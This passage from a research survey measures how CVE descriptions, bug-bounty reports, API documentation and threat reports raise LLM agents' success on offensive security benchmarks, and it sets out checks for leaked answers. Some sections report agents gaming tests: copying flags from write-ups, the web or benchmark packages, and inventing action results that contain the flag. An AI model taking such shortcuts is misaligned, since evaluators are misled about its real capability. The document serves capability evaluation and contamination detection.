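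A direct check would use three versions of the knowledge base. The first would include the template for the target's own flaw, the second only templates for other flaws of the same type, and the third a placebo. Comparing the first two would show the value of having the matching document, and comparing the second and third would show the value of learning the method. The set has 27 injection flaws, so there would be plenty of related templates. Until someone runs this test, the 20-point gain should be counted as evidence about target-specific documents.

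### Benchmarks that reveal more at each level

BountyBench turns the amount of information into a scale. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 vulnerabilities in 25 open-source systems, for each of which a company had paid a reward to the person who reported it. The agent receives the code and a running copy of the system. Its information about the flaw comes in four levels:

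| Level | What the agent learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No information | That it should find a flaw | The code and the running system |
| Type of weakness | The flaw's category in CWE, a public list of weakness types | A user can bypass an authorisation check |
| Type and title | What the flaw allows | A user can delete any organisation's project |
| Full report | The details that the original finder sent to the company | The affected code and the steps to reproduce the flaw |

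Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. The agents' average success rate was 4.1% with no information and 46.9% with the full report. OpenAI's o3 in Codex CLI, a coding tool, did best with no information at 12.5% but came fourth with the report. A custom agent with GPT-4.1 solved no tasks without information and 55% of them with the report, so testing it only without documents would have made it look harmless.

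The 43-point average gain cannot be attributed to the report alone, because the two conditions also differed in their goal and in what else the agent received. In the full-report condition, the report came with any details the agent needed for the attack, such as account credentials, and a verifier, which is a program that checks for one particular outcome. In the no-information condition, the agent received logins where they applied but no verifier, and the task accepted any of the vulnerabilities recorded for that version of the software.

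The second level gives agents only the type of weakness, which hardly counts as a document. The eight agents together found flaws worth $9,700 in rewards with no information and $18,705 with this hint. This does not show that the number of successes doubled, because a few large rewards can dominate the total and a flaw counts again for each agent that finds it. CWE, the list of weakness types, has fewer than 1,000 entries, so an attacker without any report could run an agent once for each plausible type. This is why Zhang and colleagues compare the hint to using more computing power on the task. Anyone willing to pay for repeated attempts may therefore get some of the value of a target-specific document without having one.

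CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. Most of them are errors in how a program written in C or C++ handles memory. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one, which proves that the flaw is there without turning it into a full attack. The benchmark also has four levels:

- Level 0 provides only the vulnerable code.

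- Level 1 adds a text description, with a median length of 24 words.

- Level 2 adds a record of where the program was when a known input crashed it, including function names and line numbers.

- Level 3 adds the patch and the corrected code.

GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands scaffold reproduced 3.5% of the flaws without the description (Level 0) and 9.4% with it (Level 1), a gain of about six points. Wang and colleagues report that the crash record and the patch improved the results greatly. The description helped less with the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The agent reproduced five of these without the description and eight with it, a gain of two points. These counts are small, and newer flaws may be harder, but the results don't support the idea that descriptions help most when the model has never seen the flaw.

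Whether a patch counts as a leaked solution or a fair resource depends on whose work the test is meant to represent. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) ran ten CyberGym tasks at Level 1, which it describes as the most realistic level because a developer with a bug report has no crash record or patch. It treats both as partial leaks of the solution. Wang and colleagues have an attacker in mind instead. Vendors publish patches before every user installs them, and attackers routinely study the changes to find the flaw. An evaluator estimating the risk from one-day vulnerabilities in open-source software should include the patch, since it will usually be public.

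### The same model, very different gains

The newest models in this comparison are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. The other rows use older models.

| Test and agent | Less information | More information | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: GPT-4, five attempts | None: 7% | CVE description: 87% | +80 points |
| Zhang and colleagues: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three attempts | None: 5.0% | Full report and verifier: 67.5% | +62.5 |
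| Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4.1, three attempts | None: 0% | Full report and verifier: 55.0% | +55.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues: o3 in Codex CLI, three attempts | None: 12.5% | Full report and verifier: 47.5% | +35.0 |
| Wang and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | None: 3.5% | Short description: 9.4% | +5.9 |
| Yu and colleagues: GPT-5 in HexStrike-AI | Identifier: 54.3% | Identifier and templates: 77.1% | +22.9 |
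| Yu and colleagues: Gemini 3 Pro in HexStrike-AI | Identifier: 61.4% | Identifier and templates: 81.4% | +20.0 |

GPT-4.1 gained 55 points in BountyBench and 6 in CyberGym, so the uplift depends heavily on the task and the document. Under the simple model, one possible reason is that E was low in CyberGym. The agent failed on more than 90% of the flaws even with the description, so the search was often not the only obstacle. The agent may have to build a file in a complicated format that passes several checks before it reaches the faulty code. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each succeeded only about 10% of the time when the shortest known working input was over 100 bytes long.

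The documents also vary widely in detail, from a sentence or two in CyberGym to BountyBench reports that can list the steps. Real CVE entries may still be vaguer than CyberGym's descriptions. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write those descriptions by rephrasing the developers' notes on each patch, and they removed cases in which the notes had too little information about the flaw.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) warns that a description may cover several defects when the patch fixes only one path to them, and that a misleading description can lead the agent to a different defect. The agent might then follow the description and still fail the test, which would make target-specific documents look less useful than they are.

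The apparent uplift depends just as much on what counts as success without a description. At CyberGym's Level 0, the agent has to trigger the one flaw that the benchmark selected and gets no credit for finding another, which lowers the baseline and increases the apparent uplift. *CVE-Bench* has the opposite effect, because an agent without a description can succeed through an easier flaw than the official one. Each of its 40 web applications accepts any of eight kinds of damage, such as reading private files or logging in as the administrator.

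AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent running on GPT-4o, had a higher success rate over five attempts without descriptions of the target's vulnerability than with them. In the logs, it sometimes found easier flaws when it had no description, whereas the description directed it to a harder one. A document about a real flaw can therefore lower the success rate when the attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

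CVE-Bench's original figures are too uncertain for the table. The results section gives the best success rates as 13% without the description and 25% with it, but the introduction gives the best rate with the description as 13%. The grading had errors too. According to *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post on the blog of Daniel Kang, who helped create the benchmark, the first version counted a failed login as a success in two tasks. In a third, attackers could open the administrator's page without credentials. Agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5% after one of the corrections in the new version.

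An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by recording, in both conditions, whether the agent exploited the described flaw and whether it exploited any flaw. The first measure shows how much the document helps the agent exploit the flaw it describes, and the second is closer to what an attacker wants.

Newer benchmarks put more weight on finding the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which agents must identify a flaw, reproduce it and repair it. According to Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub (2026), ZeroDayBench moves 22 critical flaws from real CVEs into different software and tests agents at five levels of information. Its task is defensive, but the design would suit a test of whether documents help, because a model can't identify the affected product from a memorized CVE alone.

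Models are getting better at finding flaws without a description. Wang and colleagues let agents search freely for unknown flaws in the latest versions of 431 projects, and confirmed 7 distinct new vulnerabilities found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. If this improvement continues, descriptions will save later models less work. But later models may also exploit known flaws more often, which would increase the uplift from descriptions. None of these studies measures both effects for a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the uplift is growing or shrinking overall.

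### When an attacker would have the right document

All these experiments measure how much it helps to know what the flaw is and where it is, along with any instructions that come with that knowledge. An attacker gets this benefit only if a document about the target's flaw exists and the attacker can find it. No such document exists for a flaw that nobody has reported, while a one-day vulnerability has a public description by definition, though it may be a short CVE entry with no proof of concept.

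The attacker must then match the document to the target, which takes some knowledge of the product and version the target runs. The agents in Yu and colleagues' study often failed at this step. Without templates, they named the correct CVE for only 46% to 61% of the systems. Even an agent with a complete copy of the CVE list would have to choose the right entry.

If q is the share of targets for which the attacker finds the matching document, and the document does nothing on the others, then:

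average gain across targets = q × gain when the document matches

With a q of one in four, a 20-point gain becomes 5 points, or less if the wrong documents mislead the agent.

However, an attacker who doesn't care which organisation to attack can first pick a recent vulnerability with a good description and then look for systems that still have it, so q is close to one. The experiments with matching documents represent this attacker fairly well, but they overstate the benefit for someone who has to break into one particular company. Patching quickly protects against the first kind of attacker more than any limit on a model's search tools would, because the document no longer helps once the flaw is fixed.

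These studies also say little about retrieval as such. CyberGym, BountyBench and CVE-Bench give the description to the agent directly, as if a perfect search engine had chosen it. A retrieval test would put the correct description in a large corpus with entries for other versions of the same product and similar flaws in competing ones. The score with no document and the score with the correct document supplied give a natural scale for the result:

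share of the possible gain = (score with search − score with no document) / (score with document supplied − score with no document)

In BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 5% without information and 67.5% with everything supplied. If the same agent had to find the report itself and scored 30%, search would have produced 25 of the possible 62.5 percentage points of improvement, or 40%.

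## Testing API documentation, tool manuals and threat reports

An agent that knows which flaw a target has must still write code or run tools to exploit it, and it can fail by calling a function that doesn't exist or passing the wrong arguments. API documentation and tool manuals should reduce these mistakes, while threat reports should help more with deciding what to do next. Controlled tests of these documents on offensive tasks are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary programming and from knowledge tests.

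### Documentation for unfamiliar libraries

In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models documentation for four Python libraries that appear in relatively little public code. In each task, the model saw a few lines of code and the expected output, and had to fill in one missing call. For Ibis, one of these libraries, the average pass rate was 19% without documents, 57% with five documents found by search and 74% with only the right document. For Pandas, a very popular library, the rates were 56%, 80% and 91%.

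These gains probably overstate how much retrieval helps. The researchers made each task by deleting a line from the example code in a function's documentation, and the model could then retrieve the documentation with that line intact. They did this to find the upper limit of what retrieval could achieve. In a second test, on 133 functions from the Ivy library, they gave the model the right document but with a different example from the one in the task.

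| Model | No document | Document with a different example | Document with no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |

The average gain was 28 points, so documentation can help a lot even when it doesn't contain the answer. Removing the example added another 7 points, because models often copied its arguments when the task needed different ones. A security agent could similarly copy a sample command from a manual when its target system needs a different one. But Ivy may be a special case because its functions mirror those of well-known libraries, so a model that knows a function's name can often guess how to use it.

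The type of search mattered too. Keyword search put the right document among its first five results in 72% to 94% of tasks, compared with 21% to 72% at best for two embedding models. Function names, like version numbers, are exact strings that keyword search can match directly. When the query was a plain English description, keyword search found the right document only 31% of the time. Tool manuals will probably pose the same problem, because an agent may have to search for what an option does without having its name.

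### Fewer wrong calls and wrong arguments

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines which mistakes documentation prevents. The main test used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 1,670 tasks involving functions added or changed since the end of 2023. The researchers gave the model one part of the documentation at a time and classified each failure.

Without documentation, the model chose the wrong function or invented one in 83.1% of the tasks. Telling it the function's name cut this to 41.9%. Adding details of the parameters then reduced wrong arguments from 19.4% of tasks to 6.6%.

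| Documentation supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Prose description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

An example gives the function's name and shows how its arguments fit together, which probably explains why examples alone work so well. A prose description may explain the function clearly and still leave the model unable to call it. Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose parameters had changed, but made almost no difference for entirely new functions.

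These scores are useful for comparing parts of the documentation, but they exaggerate its overall value because both rules for choosing tasks favored those on which documents help. Liu and colleagues kept a task only if the model had failed it three times without documentation and a stronger model could solve it with everything supplied.

Search also did worse than supplying the right documentation directly, even when the five results included the right function. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one search for a function that checks how a string starts also returned the function that checks how it ends, and the model chose the wrong one. A possible remedy, from work by Jain and colleagues cited in *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), is to fetch documentation only when a function seems not to exist or the model's confidence in it is low.

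When a library has changed, documentation has to correct what the model learned about the old version. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries. With only a short note describing the change, the models used the new version at least partly in 74.6% of their programs, and 42.6% of those programs ran. When the models also had full documentation, 66.4% of the programs that used the new version ran, and the rest failed, often because of incorrect parameters. This gain comes from adding full documentation to a short note, so it isn't comparable with a gain over a closed-book model.

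How much documentation helps also depends on how familiar the library is. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) found that documentation brought strong models limited benefits overall but improved results by 20.3% to 40.1% on tasks with the least common libraries. Those libraries weren't necessarily obscure, since they included Flask and sqlite3, which programmers use widely.

### What carries over to security tools

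The most direct test of tool manuals is still Deng and colleagues' experiment, in which tool documentation raised PentestGPT's score on web challenges by 11 points. That gain is much smaller than the 28-point average in the Ivy test, although the uncertainty is large.

The gain might be modest because most failed attempts seem to need something other than a manual. Deng and colleagues attributed 26% of failed attempts to a missing tool or incorrect syntax. In *NovelAPIBench*, parameter details removed about two-thirds of the wrong arguments. As a rough estimate, if a manual fixed two-thirds of the failures in Deng's category, and every repaired attempt then succeeded, total failures would fall by 17%. PentestGPT's failures actually fell by about 15%. The two figures are close partly by luck, since a manual can't supply a missing tool.

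The programming tests also differ from security work in ways that favour documentation. In the tests, the model is given the result to produce and usually gets one attempt. A security agent must first decide what to try, and it can read an error message or a tool's built-in help and try again. Widely used security tools may also be as familiar to a model as Pandas. General programming text doesn't seem to be enough to help, since CRAKEN's agent did slightly worse with a collection of code solutions than with no documents.

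However, when an attack needs several commands to work in sequence, a small improvement in each can produce a larger improvement overall. If five independent commands each succeed 80% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 33% of the time. Raising each command to 90% raises the sequence to 59%. The difference would be smaller if the agent could correct and retry failed commands.

A useful test would use tools that are obscure or have recently changed. The agent would have the tools' built-in help in both conditions, but the full manual in only one. The test should use the logs to measure how often the agent tried invalid options, as well as how many attacks it completed. If the manual made invalid options rarer but success stayed the same, invalid options would not be the agent's main difficulty.

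### Answering questions from threat reports

Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *DefenderBench*, tested whether web pages about cyber threats help models answer multiple-choice questions about them. They measured macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance over the answer options and is usually close to plain accuracy in a test like this one. On a subset of 100 questions, the pages had these effects:

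| Model | Change with the pages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +27.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | +26.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | A substantial fall |

The gains are too large to be mostly noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74.2 on the full set of 500 questions without the pages. If the subset was about as difficult, the pages raised its score to roughly 96, which leaves little room for improvement.

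But the questions came from these same pages, which the model received directly instead of having to search for them. The near-perfect score shows that Claude could find an answer on a page known to contain it. This is closer to a test of reading comprehension than a test of whether general threat intelligence is useful.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall for Llama 3.2 1B to its limited ability to handle long inputs. This is plausible, since the model also scored below random guessing when classifying long web pages as malicious or legitimate. However, they did not include a placebo, which would have tested this explanation.

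Even a large gain on these questions would be weak evidence that a model had become better at attacks, because each question only requires picking one of four options. To carry out an attack, the agent has to think of an action, take it and respond to the result. *DefenderBench* also includes a simulated network that the agent tries to take over one computer at a time. The scores below, for models without added documents, show how far the two abilities can diverge.

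| Model | Score on the questions | Share of the simpler network taken over |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 77.4 | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.2 | 100% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71.0 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6 | 100% |

Phi-3.5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than Llama 3.3 70B but did worse at the network task than an agent choosing actions at random, which took control of 19% of the network. The researchers did not add threat reports to the network task. Doing so would have been a much more direct test, though still in a simulation with only three kinds of action.

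### Turning threat reports into test plans

In adversary emulation, testers reproduce the behaviour of a known group of attackers, with an organisation's permission, to check whether the organisation's defences detect it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Sands to Mansions*, introduced AURORA, a system that builds emulation plans from threat reports, and applied it to 250 reports.

In *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that also revises failed steps. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11 detailed reports from South Korea's internet security agency and ten reports from the AURORA study. The table also gives AURORA's own results on those ten.

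| Measure | New system, 11 Korean reports | New system, 10 AURORA reports | AURORA, same 10 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in the report that the plan covered | 52.5% | 34.7% | 23.9% |
| Techniques in the plan that came from the report | 74.0% | 27.3% | 28.3% |
| Steps that ran at the first attempt | 69.6% | 32.9% | 60.7% |
| Steps that ran after revision | 84.2% | 65.2% | No revision |

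The plans left out nearly half of the techniques in the Korean reports, but this figure may overstate the omissions. Choi and colleagues found that the model sometimes folded one technique into another step, and the measure counted that technique as missing. The share of steps that ran can also mislead, because a short plan has fewer steps that can fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was higher than Claude's, at 87.9%, but its plans averaged 13 steps and Claude's averaged 27, so Gemini completed only about half as many steps.

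None of these figures measures how much the documents helped, because every run included a report. Each run on the Korean reports also included a description of the test network, with addresses and account details, and the network was isolated with its security software switched off. The results show that a system can turn much of a report into working steps under those conditions, but not how many of those steps the model could have produced from memory or whether real defences would have stopped them.

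More detailed reports may help, but the evidence is indirect. The new system's first-attempt success rate was more than twice as high on the Korean reports, which average about 31,000 words, as on the ten AURORA reports. Reports in the AURORA collection average about 5,600 words. Choi and colleagues suggest that the missing detail caused more initial failures. The test environments also differed, so a fair test would compare full and shortened versions of the same reports in the same network.

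AURORA's higher first-attempt rate probably comes more from its 5,555 ready-made actions than from the reports, since the new system wrote its commands from scratch. After up to three rounds of revision, the new system slightly overtook AURORA. Feedback from failed commands can therefore replace some of what a tested library provides. This is another reason to expect tool manuals to help an agent less than they help a model with one attempt.

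Adding a run without the report would not be enough to measure uplift, because coverage compares the plan with the report. A model that had never seen the report would score badly even if it planned an equally effective exercise. A fairer measure would be whether the agent reached an objective that was worded identically in both conditions.

### Writing vulnerability reports

*RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval for analysis rather than exploitation. Its system reads faulty code and writes a report on the flaw and how to fix it. It searches 70 Google Project Zero reports on real attacks and 1,321 entries from MITRE's list of weakness types. The researchers tested four Falcon models on 105 code samples, and two other language models scored the system's reports out of ten.

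This experiment cannot show that retrieval improves vulnerability reports, because each model ran with ten different retrieval set-ups and never without retrieval. No set-up was best for all four models, and changing it moved a model's average score by at most 0.6 points out of ten. The abstract calls the main result, 54.21%, a quality score, but the body of the paper defines it as the rate of successful fixes according to both judges. None of the tests measured whether a model could exploit a flaw.

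### The evidence by type of document

In the table, "no controlled result" means that a study measured the task but had no run without the documents. "Not examined" means that none of the studies discussed here tested that combination.

| Document type | Task measured | Size of effect | Directness for offensive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| API documentation | Completing a library call (Chen and colleagues) | +28 points on average with the right document and a different example | Low: ordinary programming |
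| API documentation | Using changed libraries (Ashik and colleagues) | 42.6% to 66.4% of programs that adopted the change ran, compared with a short notice | Low: ordinary programming |
| API documentation | Offensive task | Not examined | Not examined |
| Tool manuals, supplied directly | Web-hacking challenges (Deng and colleagues) | +11 points, interval about −2 to +24 | High, but researchers chose material they knew was missing |
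| Tool manuals, found by search | Offensive task | Not examined | Not examined |
| Threat-intelligence pages | Multiple-choice questions (Zhang and colleagues) | +22 to +27 points for three models; a substantial fall for Llama 3.2 1B | Low: the pages were the source of the questions |
| Threat reports | Authorised adversary emulation (Choi and colleagues) | No controlled result | High for the task, but no measure of uplift |
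| Past vulnerability reports and weakness types | Writing vulnerability reports (Jamwal and colleagues) | No controlled result | Low: analysis and repair |

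## How to check that a gain is not a leaked answer

A gain from documents means little if the agent reproduced a published solution instead of working one out. Most of the challenges and flaws in these tests have published solutions. The model may have read one in training, the retrieval corpus may contain one, or the agent may find one on the web during the test.

| Route | How it shows | Effect on document uplift |
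|---|---|---|
| Training data | The agent gives the answer without examining the target | Hides it, because the closed-book score is too high |
| Retrieval corpus | A retrieved passage describes the test task or contains its flag | Inflates it, because only the score with documents rises |
| Live web search | The agent opens a write-up or a copy of the benchmark | Hides it if both conditions have the web, and inflates it if only the document condition does |

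The corpus route usually does more damage. Let s₀ and s₁ be the true success rates without and with documents. Suppose the model has memorised the solutions to a share r of the tasks. In a separate case, suppose the agent finds and uses a solution from the corpus on a share c of the tasks. If the leaked tasks are as hard as the others:

measured uplift with memorised solutions = (1 − r) × (s₁ − s₀)

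measured uplift with solutions in the corpus = (s₁ − s₀) + c × (1 − s₁)

If a model's true success rate is 40% without search and 45% with it, memorising the solutions to a fifth of the tasks shrinks the measured uplift from 5 percentage points to 4. If the corpus instead contains solutions to a tenth of the tasks, the measured uplift rises to 10.5 points. The first calculation can fail when the model has only partly memorised a solution. If a retrieved passage helps it recall the rest, memorisation increases the measured uplift instead of reducing it.

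Some leaks are easy to recognise. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes a behaviour found in tests of the EnIGMA agent, in which a model writes a series of actions and their supposed results, including the flag, in a single reply without interacting with the target. Other leaks are partial. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only the benchmark's name, pages that give context about the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. That scale was made for research agents, but it would also work for passages from a security corpus.

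The test environment can also leak answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, runs models on Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges, and discovered that agents had found a solution string in a configuration file left within their reach. The agent can use a leak like this with or without the security documents, so it distorts uplift in the same way as memorisation.

### Tracing where a flag came from

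The record of a run often shows which of these things happened, even though a correct flag alone doesn't. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. All six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, ran in D-CIPHER, the agent on which CRAKEN was built.

Their system puts each run's commands and results in order and labels each step with a phase of a penetration test. It then looks for the first step that exploits the target, the first appearance of the flag, and the flag's submission. If the flag comes from the target after an exploit, the run counts as a genuine solve. If there was no exploit first, the agent probably found the flag exposed on the target. When a flag first appears in the model's reasoning, people decide whether the model derived, remembered or guessed it.

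The attempts produced 1,056 correct flags:

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after an attack the agent carried out | 770 | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that human reviewers confirmed as a derivation | 115 | 10.9% |
| The target, with no attack shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| A leak within the run, a guess or an unclear source | 3 | 0.3% |

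In 27.1% of the successes, the answer did not come from an attack visible in the record. That figure overstates cheating, because a player can legitimately solve some cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges on paper. Excluding the confirmed derivations leaves 16.2% with no support. The unsupported share was 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small benchmark, and 31.0% on Cybench.

Milner and colleagues point out that exposed flags outnumbered remembered and looked-up ones by almost nine to one. This is good evidence that badly built challenges are a bigger problem than copied flags, but it doesn't show how much models rely on memory. A model that remembers the method from a write-up and carries it out would count as a genuine solver, so the 17 cases are a minimum for leaked solutions.

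The classification seems fairly reliable. Two models from different companies judged every run, and security researchers rechecked 92 of the results without seeing the models' verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine solve and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack was shown.

The paper describes two unsupported runs in detail, and in both, something in the environment had failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' public write-up and took the flag from there. An evaluator should confirm that every task works before the test starts, because a model can only solve a broken task by taking a shortcut.

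### Copied flags and the case for live competitions

*CTFusion*, the study by Lee and colleagues that supplied the lower D-CIPHER baseline in the discussion of write-ups, also tested D-CIPHER with and without web search. On NYU CTF Bench, the agent solved 12.59% of the tasks without search and 24.07% with it, averaged over three models. That looks like an 11-point gain from access to documents, much larger than anything CRAKEN achieved with its own corpus.

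In the logs, the researchers found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from an outside source and eight in which it used a write-up of the challenge. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. Web search added 62 solved tasks across the three models, about as many as there were copied flags. Copying could therefore explain the entire gain, although the agent might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

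Lee and colleagues then tested for memorised solutions by telling D-CIPHER, without web search, to use no prior knowledge of the task and rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, success fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They take this as evidence that much of the original score came from contamination. But an unpaired 95% interval for the fall runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance. The instruction could also have discouraged the models from using general security knowledge as well as remembered solutions.

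*CTFusion*'s main remedy for leaked answers is to test agents in competitions that are still running, when no solutions exist to memorise or find. Entering every agent as a separate team would distort the scoreboard, so it enters them all through one account. Software between the agents and the competition keeps each agent's progress separate and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

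In five live competitions in 2025, the agents solved 6.3% of the challenges on average, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Difficulty could explain part of the gap. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, suggest that the two sets are about equally hard, but the ratings cover whole events, so they are only a rough guide. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination. The three models finished in the same order on both sets, so NYU CTF Bench may still be usable for ranking models even if its scores are too high.

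Live competitions would suit a test of whether documents help, because agents with and without them can face the same new challenges at the same time. The evaluator would freeze the corpus before the competition opens, then run agents with and without it. KryptoPilot's results from live competitions don't include a run without the documents. The main drawback is the small sample. At a success rate of 6%, an agent solves only three or four of a competition's 55 challenges, and nobody can rerun the event. Stronger models would reduce this problem.

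### Tasks from before and after the cutoff

An easier way to separate recall from skill is to sort existing tasks by date. If a model does much better on tasks published before its training data ended than on equally hard tasks published later, recall is a likely reason.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *SEC-bench*, a benchmark of real flaws in C and C++ programs, using 15 tasks from each side of the cutoff. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku on writing a proof of concept and on repairing the flaw.

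| Task and model | Solved before the cutoff | Solved after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept, GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Proof of concept, Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Repair, GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Repair, Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

No pair differs by more than one task, and the test for an overall difference gave p = 0.27. The design is useful, but the sample was too small to rule out a serious leak. Even a fall from five solved tasks to one would give p ≈ 0.17. The proof-of-concept scores, which matter most for offensive skill, were also too low to fall much further.

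The researchers sorted the flaws by the date their CVE numbers were reserved, which can be well before the details appear. Some flaws in the "before" group may therefore have become public only after the cutoff, which would make the groups look more alike.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) makes a larger comparison, between 58 Linux kernel flaws from before the cutoff and 42 from after it. The agent had to trigger each flaw using its patch, without internet access. One of the two model configurations succeeded on 48.3% of the older flaws and 45.2% of the newer ones, and the other on 58.6% and 52.4%. The researchers checked that the two groups had similar proportions of the hardest kinds of flaw.

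Neither fall is statistically significant, but the interval for the larger one runs from about −14 to +26 points, so a substantial effect of memory is still possible. The runs that succeeded with a single attempted exploit are better evidence, because an agent reciting a published exploit should succeed on its first attempt. Ten of these 16 runs (63%) involved older flaws, close to the 58% of all the flaws that were older, so there is no obvious sign of recitation.

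Cutoff tests also go out of date quickly. *SEC-bench* reported at most 18.0% success on proofs of concept in 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 solved 201 of 344 tasks (58%) in its harder successor, *SEC-bench Pro*. Each new model needs a new set of tasks published after its training cutoff, and a later cutoff leaves fewer to choose from.

### Do documents help more after the cutoff?

If documents work by supplying facts that the model lacks, they should help most with flaws that became public after the cutoff. Testing this takes four success rates, two on each side of the cutoff:

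difference = (uplift on tasks after the cutoff) − (uplift on tasks before the cutoff)

A positive difference would support the prediction. *CyberGym* comes closest to testing this, and its result suggests the opposite, since short descriptions helped GPT-4.1 less with flaws from after its cutoff. Without descriptions, GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3.5% of the flaws both in the full set and among the newer ones, so memorised solutions don't seem to have raised the baseline for the older flaws. But it reproduced too few of the newer flaws to settle the question.

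The GPT-4 experiment by Fang and colleagues is also inconclusive. The agent exploited only one flaw without a description, and the date of that flaw determines whether the uplift was larger before or after the cutoff. If it was older, the uplift was 75 points for flaws from before the cutoff and 82 points for later ones. If it was newer, the figures are 100 and 73.

When the documents are general guides, the dates of both the task and the guide matter. The model could have memorised the solution to an old task, and an old guide may contain nothing new to the model. For example, a guide from 2019 may not help with a challenge from last week, because the model has probably already read the guide. A fair test of general guides would use only tasks published after the model's training cutoff, and would compare guides from before the cutoff with guides from after it.

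### A checking procedure

The first two checks below apply when the aim is to measure the effect of method documents. If the evaluator deliberately supplies descriptions or templates of the target's flaw, removing them would remove what the evaluation is meant to test.

1. Remove matching documents from the corpus. Search for the name of each challenge, machine, competition and CVE, and delete whatever describes a test task. CRAKEN's designers went further and excluded every write-up from the source competition, while VulnBot's may have left walkthroughs of the test machines in place. A search by name misses pages that describe the task without naming it.

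2. Search for near-duplicates. Cut each known solution and each document into overlapping runs of, say, eight words, and calculate the share of the solution's runs that also occur in the document. Dividing by the solution's length matters, because a short solution copied into a long page makes up only a small part of that page. This catches copied text but not a translation or a thorough rewording. Comparing embeddings catches more of those, but it also flags harmless documents about the same technique.

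3. Replace the flags. Put a new random string in each target and in the grading program, and keep a list of the old ones. An agent that submits an old flag has revealed a leak. Old flags in the closed-book runs point to training data, and old flags that appear only in the runs with documents point to the corpus. This check misses any agent that remembers or retrieves the method and then carries it out to obtain the new flag.

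4. Alter the challenges. Change names, values and the layout of the code so that a remembered solution no longer fits exactly. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, did this automatically to 16 challenges that strong models could already solve. The average success rate was 98.0% on the originals and 97.3% after renaming, but 55.7% when they combined renaming with several kinds of useless code. That last fall is not evidence of memorisation, because 97.9% of all the failures came from reaching the token limit. Alterations can simply make a task longer, so both conditions need to face the same altered version. A model can also still recognise the underlying technique.

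5. Read the traces. CAISI has several language models flag suspicious runs and people check them, and found that the models did this better when they had the intended solution. Reviewers also need to know what is allowed, since looking up a manual or a table of known factors is ordinary work. Searching the logs for suspicious commands is a poor substitute. The keyword detector that Milner and colleagues tried flagged 28.2% of the flags won by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. No reading of traces can reveal a method that the model remembers silently.

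6. Report the results with and without suspect tasks. Drop each suspect task from both conditions, even if the leak helped in only one. Leaks that the earlier checks missed will remain, and the tasks left over may be harder or more obscure than the original set.

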